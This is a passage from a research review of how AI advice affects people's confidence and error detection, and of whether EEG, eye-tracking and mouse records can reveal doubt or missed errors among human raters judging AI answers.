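Study 4 comes closest to a rater's position because participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it, as raters do. With no money at stake, the advice raised the share of questions that people answered wrongly from 38% to 92%. The 7% that they got right may not reflect much independent thought. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 6%, because one of the three stored AI answers about the colour of a turtle was "green", which the marking scheme accepted.

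Only Study 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with AI when no money was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake. If the ratings are roughly percentages, people without AI were about as confident as they should have been, since they got 28% right when no money was at stake and 33% when it was, but people with AI were overconfident by well over 50 points.

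Part of the rise comes from the declined questions, which people also rated, presumably low. But even if people without AI had rated every declined question at zero, their average for the rest would have been only about 36, so declining can account for at most 6 of the 46 points.

Declining to answer is a crude measure of doubt, even without AI. When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering makes money on average only for someone who is more than 50% sure. In the paid group without AI, average confidence was 37.7, yet people declined only 21% of the questions. People also declined less in Study 2 than in the other studies, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing. People may see less reason to withhold an answer if they can give it a low confidence rating.

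### When the AI contradicts a first answer

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people already hold a view and the AI disagrees, a situation the film questions don't cover. The 81 participants used a simulated symptom checker. Each read eight short patient descriptions, and for each one chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded AI voice then recommended a diagnosis, which matched the participant's choice half the time, and the participant chose and rated again.

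People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials with a contradiction and 1.2% of those with agreement. Agreement raised confidence by an average of 0.96 points. Contradiction lowered it by an average of only 0.09 points, because confidence fell by 0.36 points among people who kept their diagnosis, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

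Response time distinguished the two situations much more clearly than confidence did. The final choice took 6.0 seconds on average after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement. Timing started only after the recording had finished and the options had reappeared, so time spent listening doesn't explain the difference. A researcher who had recorded only confidence might have concluded that the contradiction had little effect.

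However, a slow choice shows only that the person and the AI disagreed, not which of them was right, because the researchers did not treat any diagnosis as the correct one. When both make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to slow the person down, and the person presumably becomes more confident.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the lopsided changes in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports existing beliefs. This is plausible for people who kept their diagnosis. The changes are harder to interpret for people who switched, because someone who sensibly trusted the AI would also change their answer and feel about as sure of the new one.

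### Confidence after right and wrong advice

Suppose people get half their answers right. Working alone, they are 80% confident in their right answers and 60% confident in their wrong ones, for an average of 70%. With AI advice, their average confidence rises to 80%. That average could come from 90% confidence in right answers and 70% in wrong ones, and confidence would then separate right from wrong as well as before. It could also come from 80% confidence in both, and confidence would then be useless for telling them apart.

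To tell these apart, researchers need a confidence rating for each answer, a known correct answer, and people who each receive both right and wrong advice, so that each person's responses to the two can be compared. Two other studies recorded confidence before and after advice, but neither answers the question.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people in one experiment and 300 in another planned events such as a camping trip. The researchers had deleted important steps from the AI's advice, so it was incomplete rather than wrong. In the second experiment, which assigned advice at random, people who received the advice included 18% of the deleted steps in their plans, compared with 25% for those who didn't. An omission may be especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

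The researchers conclude that receiving advice raises people's self-confidence, but their main analysis supports a narrower claim. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between people who received advice and those who did not. However, it depended less on self-confidence before the task in the advice group (slope of 0.68) than in the other group (0.79). This suggests that advice raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and did less for the others.

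The evidence on whether more confident people still wrote better plans is mixed. In the first experiment, where people chose whether to get advice, the more confident advice-takers wrote slightly less complete plans. In the second, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice did not significantly weaken this relationship. Both analyses used confidence ratings that people gave before seeing any advice, so they provide little evidence about people's confidence after advice.

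*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) has a more suitable design. Students answered 24 questions and rated their confidence before and after consulting ChatGPT, which was wrong a third of the time. Their final confidence averaged 76.1, compared with 68.4 for students who worked alone. Their accuracy was also higher, at 72.4% compared with 65.8%, which justified most of the extra confidence. Ren reports that they accepted 62.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 39.7% for another group who first had to answer three questions about their reasons.

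But Ren does not split confidence by right and wrong advice, and some of the published figures contradict each other. If students accepted 62.4% of the wrong advice and still got 72.4% of the questions right, their answers must have matched ChatGPT's on at least 80% of the trials, but the paper reports 59%.

| Experiment | Confidence rated for each answer? | Same person got right and wrong advice? | Confidence after right and wrong advice |
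|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first and second | No, once at the end | Yes | Can't be compared answer by answer |
| Shaw and Nave, third | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | Yes | No, nearly all of it was wrong | Can't be compared |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Yes | Unknown, as no diagnosis counted as correct | Can't be compared |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Yes | No, all of it was incomplete | Can't be compared |
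| Ren | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | In some groups | Little difference, unless people started out very confident |

The best evidence is therefore Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Confidence averaged 82.2% on the puzzles with the chatbot and 77.5% on the one without it. Confidence was no lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong than when it was set to be right. Judging by the margin of error, any true difference was probably no more than about 2 points. If people again didn't open the chat in about half of the trials, the difference could be as much as about 4 points among those who read the advice. Even that would be well below the 10-point drops that De Neys and colleagues found when people worked alone.

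Yet confidence still partly predicted which answers were right, with the odds of a right answer 22% higher for each extra 10 points of confidence. For example, if people were right half the time when they were 70% confident, they would be right 55% of the time at 80% and about 64% at 100%. The 22% figure corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64 under the bell-curve assumption used for the reasoning experiments.

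These two findings seem to conflict. People got 74% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 38% when it was wrong, so if confidence followed correctness, it should have been higher when the chatbot was right. Most likely, confidence distinguished between people facing the same kind of trial, such as someone who had worked out a puzzle and someone who had guessed, but didn't reflect whether the advice was good. The analysis also included puzzles that people solved without opening the chat, so some of the remaining signal may have nothing to do with AI advice.

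For rating work, it would be most useful to know whether people who accepted the AI's answer were less confident when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave collected the ratings needed to test this but do not report the result.

In the first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI with a record of good advice made its final claim on the questions people had been least sure about. It shifted their confidence towards its side by about 46 points when that claim was false, and by 45 points over all final claims. Across the four experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. This is only a hint, because the comparison is mostly between different people and the groups were small (24 people heard the false claim behind the 46-point figure). Still, it makes sense that people need some view of their own before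 a false claim can strike them as odd.

### Has the doubt gone, or is it only hidden?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three reasons why people stop saying "I don't know". They may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer once one is available, or a fluent answer may prevent the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. If people merely find it easier to commit, they still have doubts that go unrecorded, but if fluency prevents the feeling of uncertainty, there is no doubt to recover. The large rise in stated confidence is evidence against easier commitment being the full explanation, since people who were privately unsure could have given a low confidence rating.

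Study 4 provides the strongest evidence that some doubt survives. People saw the same kind of wrong advice whether or not money was at stake, and nobody received feedback. Yet they answered 92% of questions wrongly without money at stake and 79% with it. About half of the difference came from more right answers and half from more people declining to answer.

The researchers did not check whether paid participants looked up the answers, and some could have. But money made no difference to the number of right answers among people without AI, who had just as much reason to cheat. Some people seem to have had a better answer, or at least a reservation, that they set aside when no money depended on it. The money may also have made people think harder, creating doubts they would not otherwise have had.

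Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggests the same thing. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But those who rejected an answer had acted on their doubt, and a label would record it. Suppressed doubt could only exist among people who accepted an answer, and there is little evidence of it in that group.

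On balance, these experiments suggest that wrong advice leaves little doubt in people who have no view of their own, and some doubt in people who do. In Study 4, 79% of the answers were still wrong when mistakes cost money, so the group with views of their own may be fairly small. However, the film questions were extreme, because few people can remember the car in an Italian comedy. Raters often know more about the answers they judge.

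AI answers would also make any fixed confidence cut-off unreliable. Suppose a developer tested a cut-off on people working without AI, then used it to flag every label with a confidence below 50%. In Study 2, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 once advice was available. The cut-off would then flag far fewer answers, even though many more answers were wrong. Developers would have to set the cut-off by testing it on people who can see AI answers.

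### Advice-takers are not raters

Participants in these experiments answered questions with AI help and were not asked to judge the AI's answers. A rater's task is to judge the answer, which should make doubt both more likely and easier to express.

It may not make a large difference, since the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues were asked to judge correctness and still approved many wrong answers.

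In three of the studies, participants answered each question before they saw any advice, so the researchers could measure how much their confidence changed. Raters usually start by reading the AI's answer, so there is no earlier judgement to compare with their rating unless the developer asks for one before showing the answer.

Preference comparisons also differ in that the rater sees two answers, which often disagree. If disagreement slows people down, as it did with the symptom checker, raters might take longer over every such pair, even when they choose correctly. A slow choice would then show that the rater had noticed a conflict, but not whether they had resolved it correctly.

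## Gaze and brain recordings of errors that people miss

People who confidently accept a wrong answer may still have reacted to the error in a way they could not report. Their eyes may have stayed on it slightly longer, or their brain activity may have changed as they read it. Gaze or brain recordings might then reveal errors that asking about confidence would miss. Researchers have looked for such reactions in people reading false sentences and in radiologists searching scans for tumours. Radiologists look longer at many of the tumours they miss. Studies of readers have mostly found no such reaction to missed errors, but the experiment closest to rating work recorded too few missed errors to be conclusive.

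### Brain responses to an AI model's mistakes

That experiment, reported in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they checked image descriptions by a small AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers chose 60 descriptions that contained mistakes, such as wrong counts or objects that weren't in the picture. From each one they took a sentence with a clear error and a sentence without, 120 in all.

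Participants saw a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time, with each word shown for three quarters of a second. They then answered yes or no to whether the sentence matched the picture. The picture was gone by then, so they answered from memory.

On average, people judged 84.29% of the sentences correctly. They caught 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on the type, so each person missed only about seven of the 60. Most of their other mistakes came from rejecting correct sentences.

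The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage. The response to a single word is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers average the responses to many words of the same kind, timed from the moment each word appears. The average has a series of peaks, each named for its direction (N for negative, P for positive) and its rough timing in milliseconds.

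Zhu and colleagues compared the responses to errors that people caught, errors they missed, and correct words they accepted. The table shows the number of scalp regions, out of seven, where each pair differed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

| Response | Time after the word appears | Usual interpretation | Caught errors vs correct words | Caught vs missed errors | Missed errors vs correct words |
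|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100 | 50–120 ms | Early visual attention | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| P200 | 120–280 ms | Attention to something that stands out | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| N400 | 280–550 ms | Fitting a word's meaning to its context | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P600 | 550–750 ms | Rechecking something that doesn't fit | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Caught errors produced stronger responses than correct words at every stage. Responses to missed errors did not differ reliably from responses to correct words at any stage, even before the correction.

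The researchers do see one hint of unconscious detection. The N400 did not differ significantly between caught and missed errors, so people may have registered a clash in meaning even when they approved the sentence. This evidence is weak because the N400 also did not differ significantly between missed errors and correct words, and the same reasoning would then imply that people had registered nothing. The difference between caught and missed errors also came close to significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.057 in five of the seven regions.

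The team then trained classifiers to recognise errors from the recordings. For caught errors, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on single words when trained and tested on the same person, and 0.86 when tested on someone new. On whole sentences, the best AUCs were 0.97 and 0.98. For missed errors, every AUC was between 0.49 and 0.57, no better than chance.

The high figures are of little use for correcting labels, because people who catch an error answer "no", and the label already records that. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise people's verdicts instead of the errors, since every caught error in the comparison ended in a "no" and every correct word ended in a "yes". Correct sentences that people wrongly rejected could have shown which of the two the classifiers had learned, but the researchers left them out.

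Zhu and colleagues also report that EEG detected errors better than four automatic methods, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.85 to 0.89. For this test they averaged the brain responses of all 27 people. A vote among the same people would probably have done very well too.

### What seven misses per person can rule out

The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of recordings, so with about seven missed errors and 53 caught ones per person, the average for missed errors was nearly three times as noisy. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, and conclude that missed errors had no medium-sized or large effect on brain responses. That conclusion is a little too strong, since they would fail to detect a difference of that size one time in five.

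The published test statistics give rough effect sizes. Caught errors differed most from correct words in the P600 at the centre of the scalp, where the average difference was about 1.1 times its standard deviation across people. The figure for missed errors was about 0.2, with a margin of error extending up to about 0.6. Most missed errors therefore can't have produced the full response, but they may have produced a weaker one, or a few may have produced a strong one. If a quarter had produced the full response and the rest none, the average would have been roughly 0.3. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect that, even though doubt about a quarter of missed errors would be valuable to recover.

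The classifiers' failure is even less informative. They also failed to distinguish caught errors from missed ones, with AUCs at chance, between 0.46 and 0.55. If missed errors looked just like correct words, this should have been about as easy as distinguishing caught errors from correct words. The classifiers most likely failed because they had too few examples. A classifier trained on one person had about six missed errors to learn from, each described by 760 numbers, and most of the classifiers put nearly every word in the more common category. Those trained on 26 people together had about 180 missed errors and did no better, although differences between people's brains also made their task harder.

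A more useful test would be to train a classifier on caught errors and correct words, then see how it scores the missed errors. If people had half noticed some of them, those should score higher than correct words. Collecting more missed errors would also help, but it is slow. At the same miss rate, getting 50 missed errors per person would take about 430 errors and as many correct sentences, or roughly seven hours of recording, though using harder errors would shorten that.

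The experiment also can't separate half-noticed errors from unnoticed ones, because Zhu and colleagues report no confidence ratings. Some participants may have had no doubt to recover. They may never have taken in the relevant part of the picture, and someone who didn't notice how many birds there were has no reason to doubt a sentence with the wrong number. Or they may have briefly stopped paying attention, which fits the weaker early responses (N100 and P200) in some regions when people went on to miss the error.

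Raters also read differently. In this set-up, the sentences appeared at 80 words a minute, about a third of normal reading speed. People could not go back, whereas a rater with a vague sense that something is wrong can reread the passage.

### False wording that readers pass over

Psychologists have long studied errors that readers miss even though they know the facts. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports that nearly 90% of people answered "yes" when asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister, even though a man who has a widow is dead. The usual explanation is *shallow processing*, in which readers take in the general sense of a sentence without working out what every word implies.

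If shallow processing fully explains missed errors, they should leave no trace, because the reader never used the information that would have revealed them. Two experiments support this. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (Bohan and Sanford, 2008) tracked people's eyes as they read passages with errors of this kind, and found that reading was disrupted only when people also reported the error. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011) used EEG and questions such as where to bury the survivors of an air crash, and found no evidence that people unconsciously detected the errors they missed. It also found that these hard-to-spot errors did not produce an N400, whereas obvious errors did, so a missing N400 is poor evidence that a reader had no doubt about a fluent falsehood.

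The 2008 paper reports one experiment from Bohan's thesis, which included four eye-tracking experiments and one with EEG. Across all of them, Bohan found some signs that people had processed missed errors unconsciously, but said the effects were weak and needed replication.

Confidence ratings give a more positive result. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, asked people trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word. One question was who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. Participants first answered in a hurry while doing a memory task, then answered again with no time limit. In three experiments, people who missed the error were less confident in their answers than people who answered the version without an error, even when they had to hurry.

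People may have partly noticed that Snow White was out of place. But the wrong name could also have lowered their confidence without any sense of an error, just by making the answer harder to remember, since "Snow White" is a worse reminder of the prince with the slipper than "Cinderella" is. Either way, asking people how sure they were revealed a difference for the kind of error where gaze and EEG have shown little or nothing, and asking is much cheaper than recording either one.

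### Tumours that radiologists look at but do not report

Radiologists miss up to about 30% of tumours and other findings on X-rays, often after looking in the right place. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) describes the team's earlier eye-tracking work, in which readers had looked directly and at length at about 65% of the lung tumours they missed. Their gaze stayed on areas with missed tumours for 2.44 seconds on average, compared with 2.76 seconds for tumours they reported and 0.51 seconds for areas they correctly treated as healthy.

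A long look doesn't necessarily mean doubt. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of this research, reports that radiologists looked longest at the tumours they reported, although people generally assume that a longer look means a less confident viewer. Gaze time seems to show that something deserved attention, whatever the person then decided about it. That may be enough for finding missed errors, because the useful cases are places that someone examined closely and then passed as normal.

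More recent work suggests that radiologists may react even to tumours they never consciously consider. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists and six people without medical training searched 18 chest CT scans. Nine of the scans contained a total of 16 nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules. They looked at the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds on average, compared with 175 at the same places on normal scans, and their pupils were about 7% larger in area. Larger pupils can be a sign of arousal. The untrained group showed no significant difference on either measure.

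DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that training lets radiologists detect nodules unconsciously. The longer looks are fairly good evidence that something about the missed nodules held the radiologists' attention, but they don't prove that detection was unconscious, since a radiologist might briefly consider a spot, dismiss it and forget about it. The pupil result is weaker evidence, because the difference in pupil area in the untrained group was about three times as large, in the opposite direction, and still not significant, which shows how much this measure varies with only six people.

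*Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference abstract from the same project, reports that a machine-learning system located 78% of missed nodules from gaze and arousal alone. The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and a system that flagged most of the lung could also find 78% of the nodules, so the figure can't be compared with an AUC.

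### Showing people where their gaze lingered

If long looks mark possible mistakes, sending people back to those places might help. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski recorded where readers looked during a first search of chest X-rays, then circled every area they had looked at for more than a second and asked them to look again. Krupinski and colleagues report that overall performance improved by 16 percentage points. Compared with a second look without circles, correct reports of tumours rose by 20% and false reports fell by 27%. If the circles had only made readers more willing to report tumours, both correct and false reports would have risen.

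Later experiments by the same team showed that much of the benefit came from the circles themselves. When the researchers circled places likely to contain tumours, without using any gaze data, performance improved by 21%. In the 1993 paper, five trainee radiologists looked for faint simulated tumours. With 15 seconds of free search, their ratings had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. When two lines pointed them to one spot before the image flashed up, the AUC rose to 0.61. Adding a circle on the image raised it to 0.77. Images without tumours had circles in matching places, so a circle did not reveal whether a tumour was present. The circles seem to have helped by screening out distracting detail nearby.

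Gaze data could still help in choosing where to put the circle. In the version without gaze data, the researchers chose places likely to contain tumours, but a developer who wants to highlight doubtful passages in an AI answer doesn't know where the errors are.

In another of the 1993 experiments, four trainees had to report tumours both inside a marked area and just outside it. Adding a circle raised the share they found inside from 59% to 81% but lowered the share they found outside from 35% to 18%. Highlighting one suspicious sentence for a rater could similarly make an error in the next sentence easier to miss.

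Other researchers have had much less success with gaze feedback. In *The effect of feedback on performance in a fracture detection task*, Donovan, Manning and colleagues (2005) showed 36 people wrist X-rays, some with fractures. After each decision, people saw the same image with circles where their eyes had rested and rated it again. Eight experts and nine third-year radiography students became significantly less accurate. First-year students and people with no training did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the second look made experienced readers unsure about an easy task. Nobody took a second look without circles, so the circles may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

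The team's next experiment fixed that problem. In *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, Donovan, Manning and Crawford tested 40 people on 30 chest X-rays with 28 nodules in total. Half saw where their eyes had moved and rested before they judged each image again, and the other half just had a second look. Accuracy rose by 3.3% on average with feedback and did not change significantly without it. First-year students gained 8.4% with feedback and 5.3% with only a second look, so feedback itself may have added about three points. Experts did not benefit. These comparisons by experience are rough because each subgroup had only five people.

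Two studies from 2017 found no reliable benefit, but they tested a different kind of feedback, which showed people where they had or hadn't looked. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which 109 people searched for a faint shape, mostly in outdoor photographs. The feedback helped in only one experiment, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment with more targets. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) also found no improvement from marking the areas that people had already searched. This kind of feedback is meant to help people who never looked at the target, so these results are weak evidence about whether feedback would help people who looked at it for a long time and rejected it.

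Researchers are building AI tools that use gaze to find likely mistakes. The Radiological Society of North America describes one called CoRaX, which combines a radiologist's gaze and written report and alerts the radiologist only when necessary. Its developers tested it on simulated misses, so the results can't show how well it would work on real ones.

The best evidence for gaze feedback comes mainly from one team's work with chest X-rays. Even in that work, the second look helped most when something on the screen made the doubtful object easier to judge. For a rater, that might mean showing a source beside the highlighted sentence instead of only asking them to reread it.

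### Why a tumour may leave a trace when a false sentence does not

A faint tumour is in plain view and looks slightly different from the tissue around it. A radiologist may examine it for two seconds before deciding that it is a blood vessel. Because the radiologist makes the mistake while judging that particular spot, an eye tracker can record the gaze that led up to it.

The sentence is false only because of what "widow" implies, so a reader who doesn't work that out has no reason to stop. Similarly, people checking the image descriptions could notice an error only if they remembered the relevant part of the picture.

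A long look is also easier to interpret on a scan than in a text, because the scan's many healthy areas show how long the same radiologist normally looks at an area with nothing wrong. In a text, people spend longer on rare words and complicated sentences, and a rater choosing between two answers may look longer at the one they like. As with response time, the developer has no error-free version of the passage to compare with.

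Some errors in AI answers probably resemble the faint tumour. A rater may stop at a reference that looks odd or a number that seems too large, check it briefly, and let it pass. In the leap-year example, a rater who half remembers the rule about centuries might read "divisible by four" twice before accepting it. Gaze would work worst on fluent errors that match common beliefs, since raters would read them without pausing.

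Gaze can also show whether people looked closely at all. The eye-tracking figures suggest that about a third of missed tumours never got a long, direct look. Raters presumably skip sentences in long answers too. They can't doubt a sentence they never read, but a record showing that they skipped it would be a good reason to trust their label less.

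## Mouse and gaze records of raters comparing two AI answers

Raters usually compare AI answers on computers without eye trackers, but a web page can still record where they point the mouse. Researchers have started to use these records, sometimes with gaze estimated from a webcam, to study how raters choose. The records carry some information about which answer a rater will pick, how sure the rater feels, and whether other raters will agree. The main studies did not test whether the records reveal wrong choices.

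### Mouse tracking began in web surveys

Survey researchers began tracking mouse movements because web surveys have no interviewer to notice when someone is confused. *Using mouse movements to predict web survey response difficulty* (Horwitz, Kreuter and Conrad, 2017) found in a laboratory study that certain movements predicted how difficult people said a question was. These included resting the mouse on the text for more than two seconds and moving back and forth between parts of the page. The movements also improved on predictions from response time alone.

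A larger test gave more modest results. Fernández-Fontelo, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting respondent difficulty in web surveys*, used a German online survey in which about 500 people answered each of three questions with a mouse. About half of them saw a deliberately awkward version, with wordy phrasing or jumbled answer options. The best models using the full mouse record, including response time, correctly identified which version a person had seen 65.9%, 59.1% and 58.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. With response time as the only measure of behaviour, the best models were right 64.8%, 55.7% and 56.4% of the time.

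The researchers reached the higher figures only after correcting for how each person normally moved the mouse, which they measured on eight ordinary questions. Without that correction, the full record did no better than response time alone. This supports comparing raters with their own usual behaviour.

In *Detecting Respondent Burden in Online Surveys*, Leipold, Kieslich and colleagues (2024) tried to detect difficulty using questions with right answers, so hesitation can be compared with accuracy. Their 292 participants answered eight general-knowledge questions with four options each. The researchers varied whether the wrong options were close to the right one, whether the question used rare words, and whether it opened with irrelevant sentences.

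When the wrong options were close, accuracy fell by 8 or 9 percentage points, to 86%, and people paused and reversed direction more often. The extra sentences did not lower accuracy, but they raised the average number of pauses from 1.9 to 2.5 and affected pauses, reversals and response time more than the other two changes did. Anyone who treated pauses as doubt would therefore have inferred the most doubt on the long questions. AI answers vary far more in length than these questions did.

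Leipold and colleagues repeated their analysis without the wrong answers and got very similar results, so people who answered correctly evidently hesitated over the harder questions too.

### Blurred text that raters uncover with the mouse

An eye tracker can follow someone's reading word by word, but only in a laboratory, and webcams are too imprecise for the small eye movements of reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) instead blurred the text and had raters reveal it a little at a time by moving the mouse over it. They recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each $3 to judge ten pairs of AI answers. Raters picked the more helpful answer in each pair and chose a reason from a short list. The dataset, PreferRead, has 1,000 pairs from an older public collection, each judged by three raters.

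The researchers divided each page into the prompt and the two answers, and counted a section as read if the mouse spent at least a second there. They then worked out three measures:

- *Rereading* means returning to a section after moving on to another.
- *Path length* is the number of moves between sections.
- A *loop* means going back and forth between the two answers.

A rater who reads the prompt, then answer A, then answer B has a path length of 2 and hasn't reread anything. Going back to A makes the path length 3 and counts as rereading. Going to B again makes it 4 and certainly counts as a loop. The paper is inconsistent about whether the return to A alone counts as a loop.

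Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they later chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1%, and the rejected answer in 25.4%. Reading paths had an average length of 2.47, and 17.7% of them contained a loop.

Agreement between raters was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two raters picked the same answer about five times in eight. Raters who disagreed with each other were less likely to have reread something and more likely to have looped than raters who agreed. They also had longer paths (2.56 versus 2.42) and read more slowly (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word).

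Returning to an answer was therefore a good sign in these data, but going back and forth between answers was a bad one. de Langis and colleagues suggest that returning reflects careful review and going back and forth reflects indecision. This is plausible, but it makes rereading hard to use as a sign of doubt, because one extra return could change what it means.

One of the paper's examples looks a lot like suppressed doubt. A user had asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other included the off-topic claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater spent an unusually long time on that odd phrase, then chose the answer containing it, and the label records only the approval. However, nobody asked the rater what they thought of the phrase, and readers may slow down over any odd sentence.

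Raters also left many words unread. They skipped more in the answers they rejected and more towards the end of an answer. Raters who disagreed had covered about the same share of the words as raters who agreed (57% and 58%), so skipping didn't predict disagreement. Skipping could hardly predict disagreement about an error near the end of a popular answer, since raters who all stop reading before they reach the error have no reason to disagree.

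### What the difference is worth for one label

The differences in PreferRead are statistically significant but tiny. The gap in path length between raters who disagreed and raters who agreed was 0.14 moves, or about 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation was 0.97). If path lengths were roughly normally distributed, using them to detect disagreement would give an AUC of about 0.54.

Two raters disagree on about 37% of pairs overall. If a developer flagged the half of the labels with the longest paths, the disagreement rate would be roughly 40% among the flagged labels and roughly 35% among the rest. Paying for second opinions on the flagged half would therefore find only slightly more disagreements than paying for them on a random half.

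The other measures are no stronger. The published test statistic implies a difference in reading speed of about 0.1 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.53. The paper doesn't report how often agreeing and disagreeing raters looped, but if the test covered about 3,000 cases, the gap was around 4 percentage points, for an AUC of about 0.52.

Even the statistical significance is a little overstated, because the tests treated pairs of raters as independent. Each item had three raters, who form three pairs, and if one rater dissents, two of those pairs disagree. A model that combined all the measures and adjusted for each rater's habits might do better, but de Langis and colleagues did not build one.

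### Agreement is a poor substitute for correctness

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, for example when one prefers a short answer and the other a thorough one. This must be common in PreferRead, where raters chose the more helpful answer and many prompts asked for advice.

Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose 80% of raters believe a persuasive error, like the one about leap years. Two raters would then agree 68% of the time, which is higher than the average in PreferRead, but in 94% of those agreements both would have chosen the wrong answer. A system that learned to detect disagreement would treat this pair of answers as fairly clear.

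It might even penalise the only rater of the three who is right. A rater who half remembers the rule about centuries could go back and forth between the answers before choosing the correct one, leaving a long path with a loop, while the other two read the fluent but wrong answer once and approve it.

### Gaze shows when people feel unsure

Loops would be easier to interpret if the raters had also said how sure they were. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) collected confidence ratings, but for images instead of text, in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After every choice, they rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

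People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The total number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for response time. The total partly reflects how long people took, but it also reflects their higher switching rate when they were unsure.

This is much better than any result in PreferRead, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A person's own confidence should be easier to predict from their behaviour than a stranger's verdict, and it is easier to glance between two pictures than between two blurred texts. The result still supports the view that going back and forth reflects indecision, though as with slow choices, the cause may just be a weak preference.

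A practical objection is also that participants reported their confidence with a single key press, and the eye tracker recovered only part of that information. Gaze would be worth tracking only if raters refused to report their confidence, reported it carelessly, or had doubts they were unaware of. The experiment can't test whether gaze reveals doubts raters are unaware of, because it tried to predict the confidence they stated.

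In the same recordings, people's gaze began to drift towards the image they were going to pick about a second before the key press, and by the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. This happened to much the same degree whether or not they felt sure. When raters in PreferRead reread something, they returned last to their chosen answer in 74% of cases. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check, but some of those returns may just be the same drift of gaze towards the option about to be chosen.

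### Predicting the choice itself

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) aimed instead to get more training data. Users of AI systems rarely rate the answers they get, so a developer who could infer their preferences from how they read would have far more data to train on.

The researchers collected 1,336 conversations from paid online workers, 695 of them with two answers side by side. Workers picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it, and said after each one which answer they preferred. About ten times a second, the page recorded which character of the text was under the mouse and, using the webcam, which one the worker seemed to be looking at.

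From these records, Chang and colleagues calculated how far into each answer a worker got, how long they spent on it, and where in the text they were at successive moments. They also included the lengths of the question and the answers. A *random forest*, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then used these measures to predict which answer the worker had preferred. They compared it with ModernBERT, a small language model that was given only the text.

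| Information | Type of model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | ModernBERT | 55% |
| Text, mouse and gaze | ModernBERT | 59% |
| All features | Random forest | 61% |
| Best 50 features, without mouse | Random forest | 61% |
| Best 50 features, without gaze | Random forest | 63% |
| Best 50 features | Random forest | 64% |

The paper's main claim, a rise in accuracy from 55% to 64%, probably overstates the value of the recordings. The comparison changes the type of model as well as the information, and the researchers report no random forest that used text features alone. They also chose the best 50 features using all the data, including the conversations they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. When the type of model stayed the same, the recordings added about 3 points. The random forest with every feature, which needed no selection, beat the text-only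 model by about 5 points.

Even a gain of that size is notable, because the choices were hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, was given the same answers and predicted 53% of the choices correctly, hardly better than guessing.

### Scrolling and answer length

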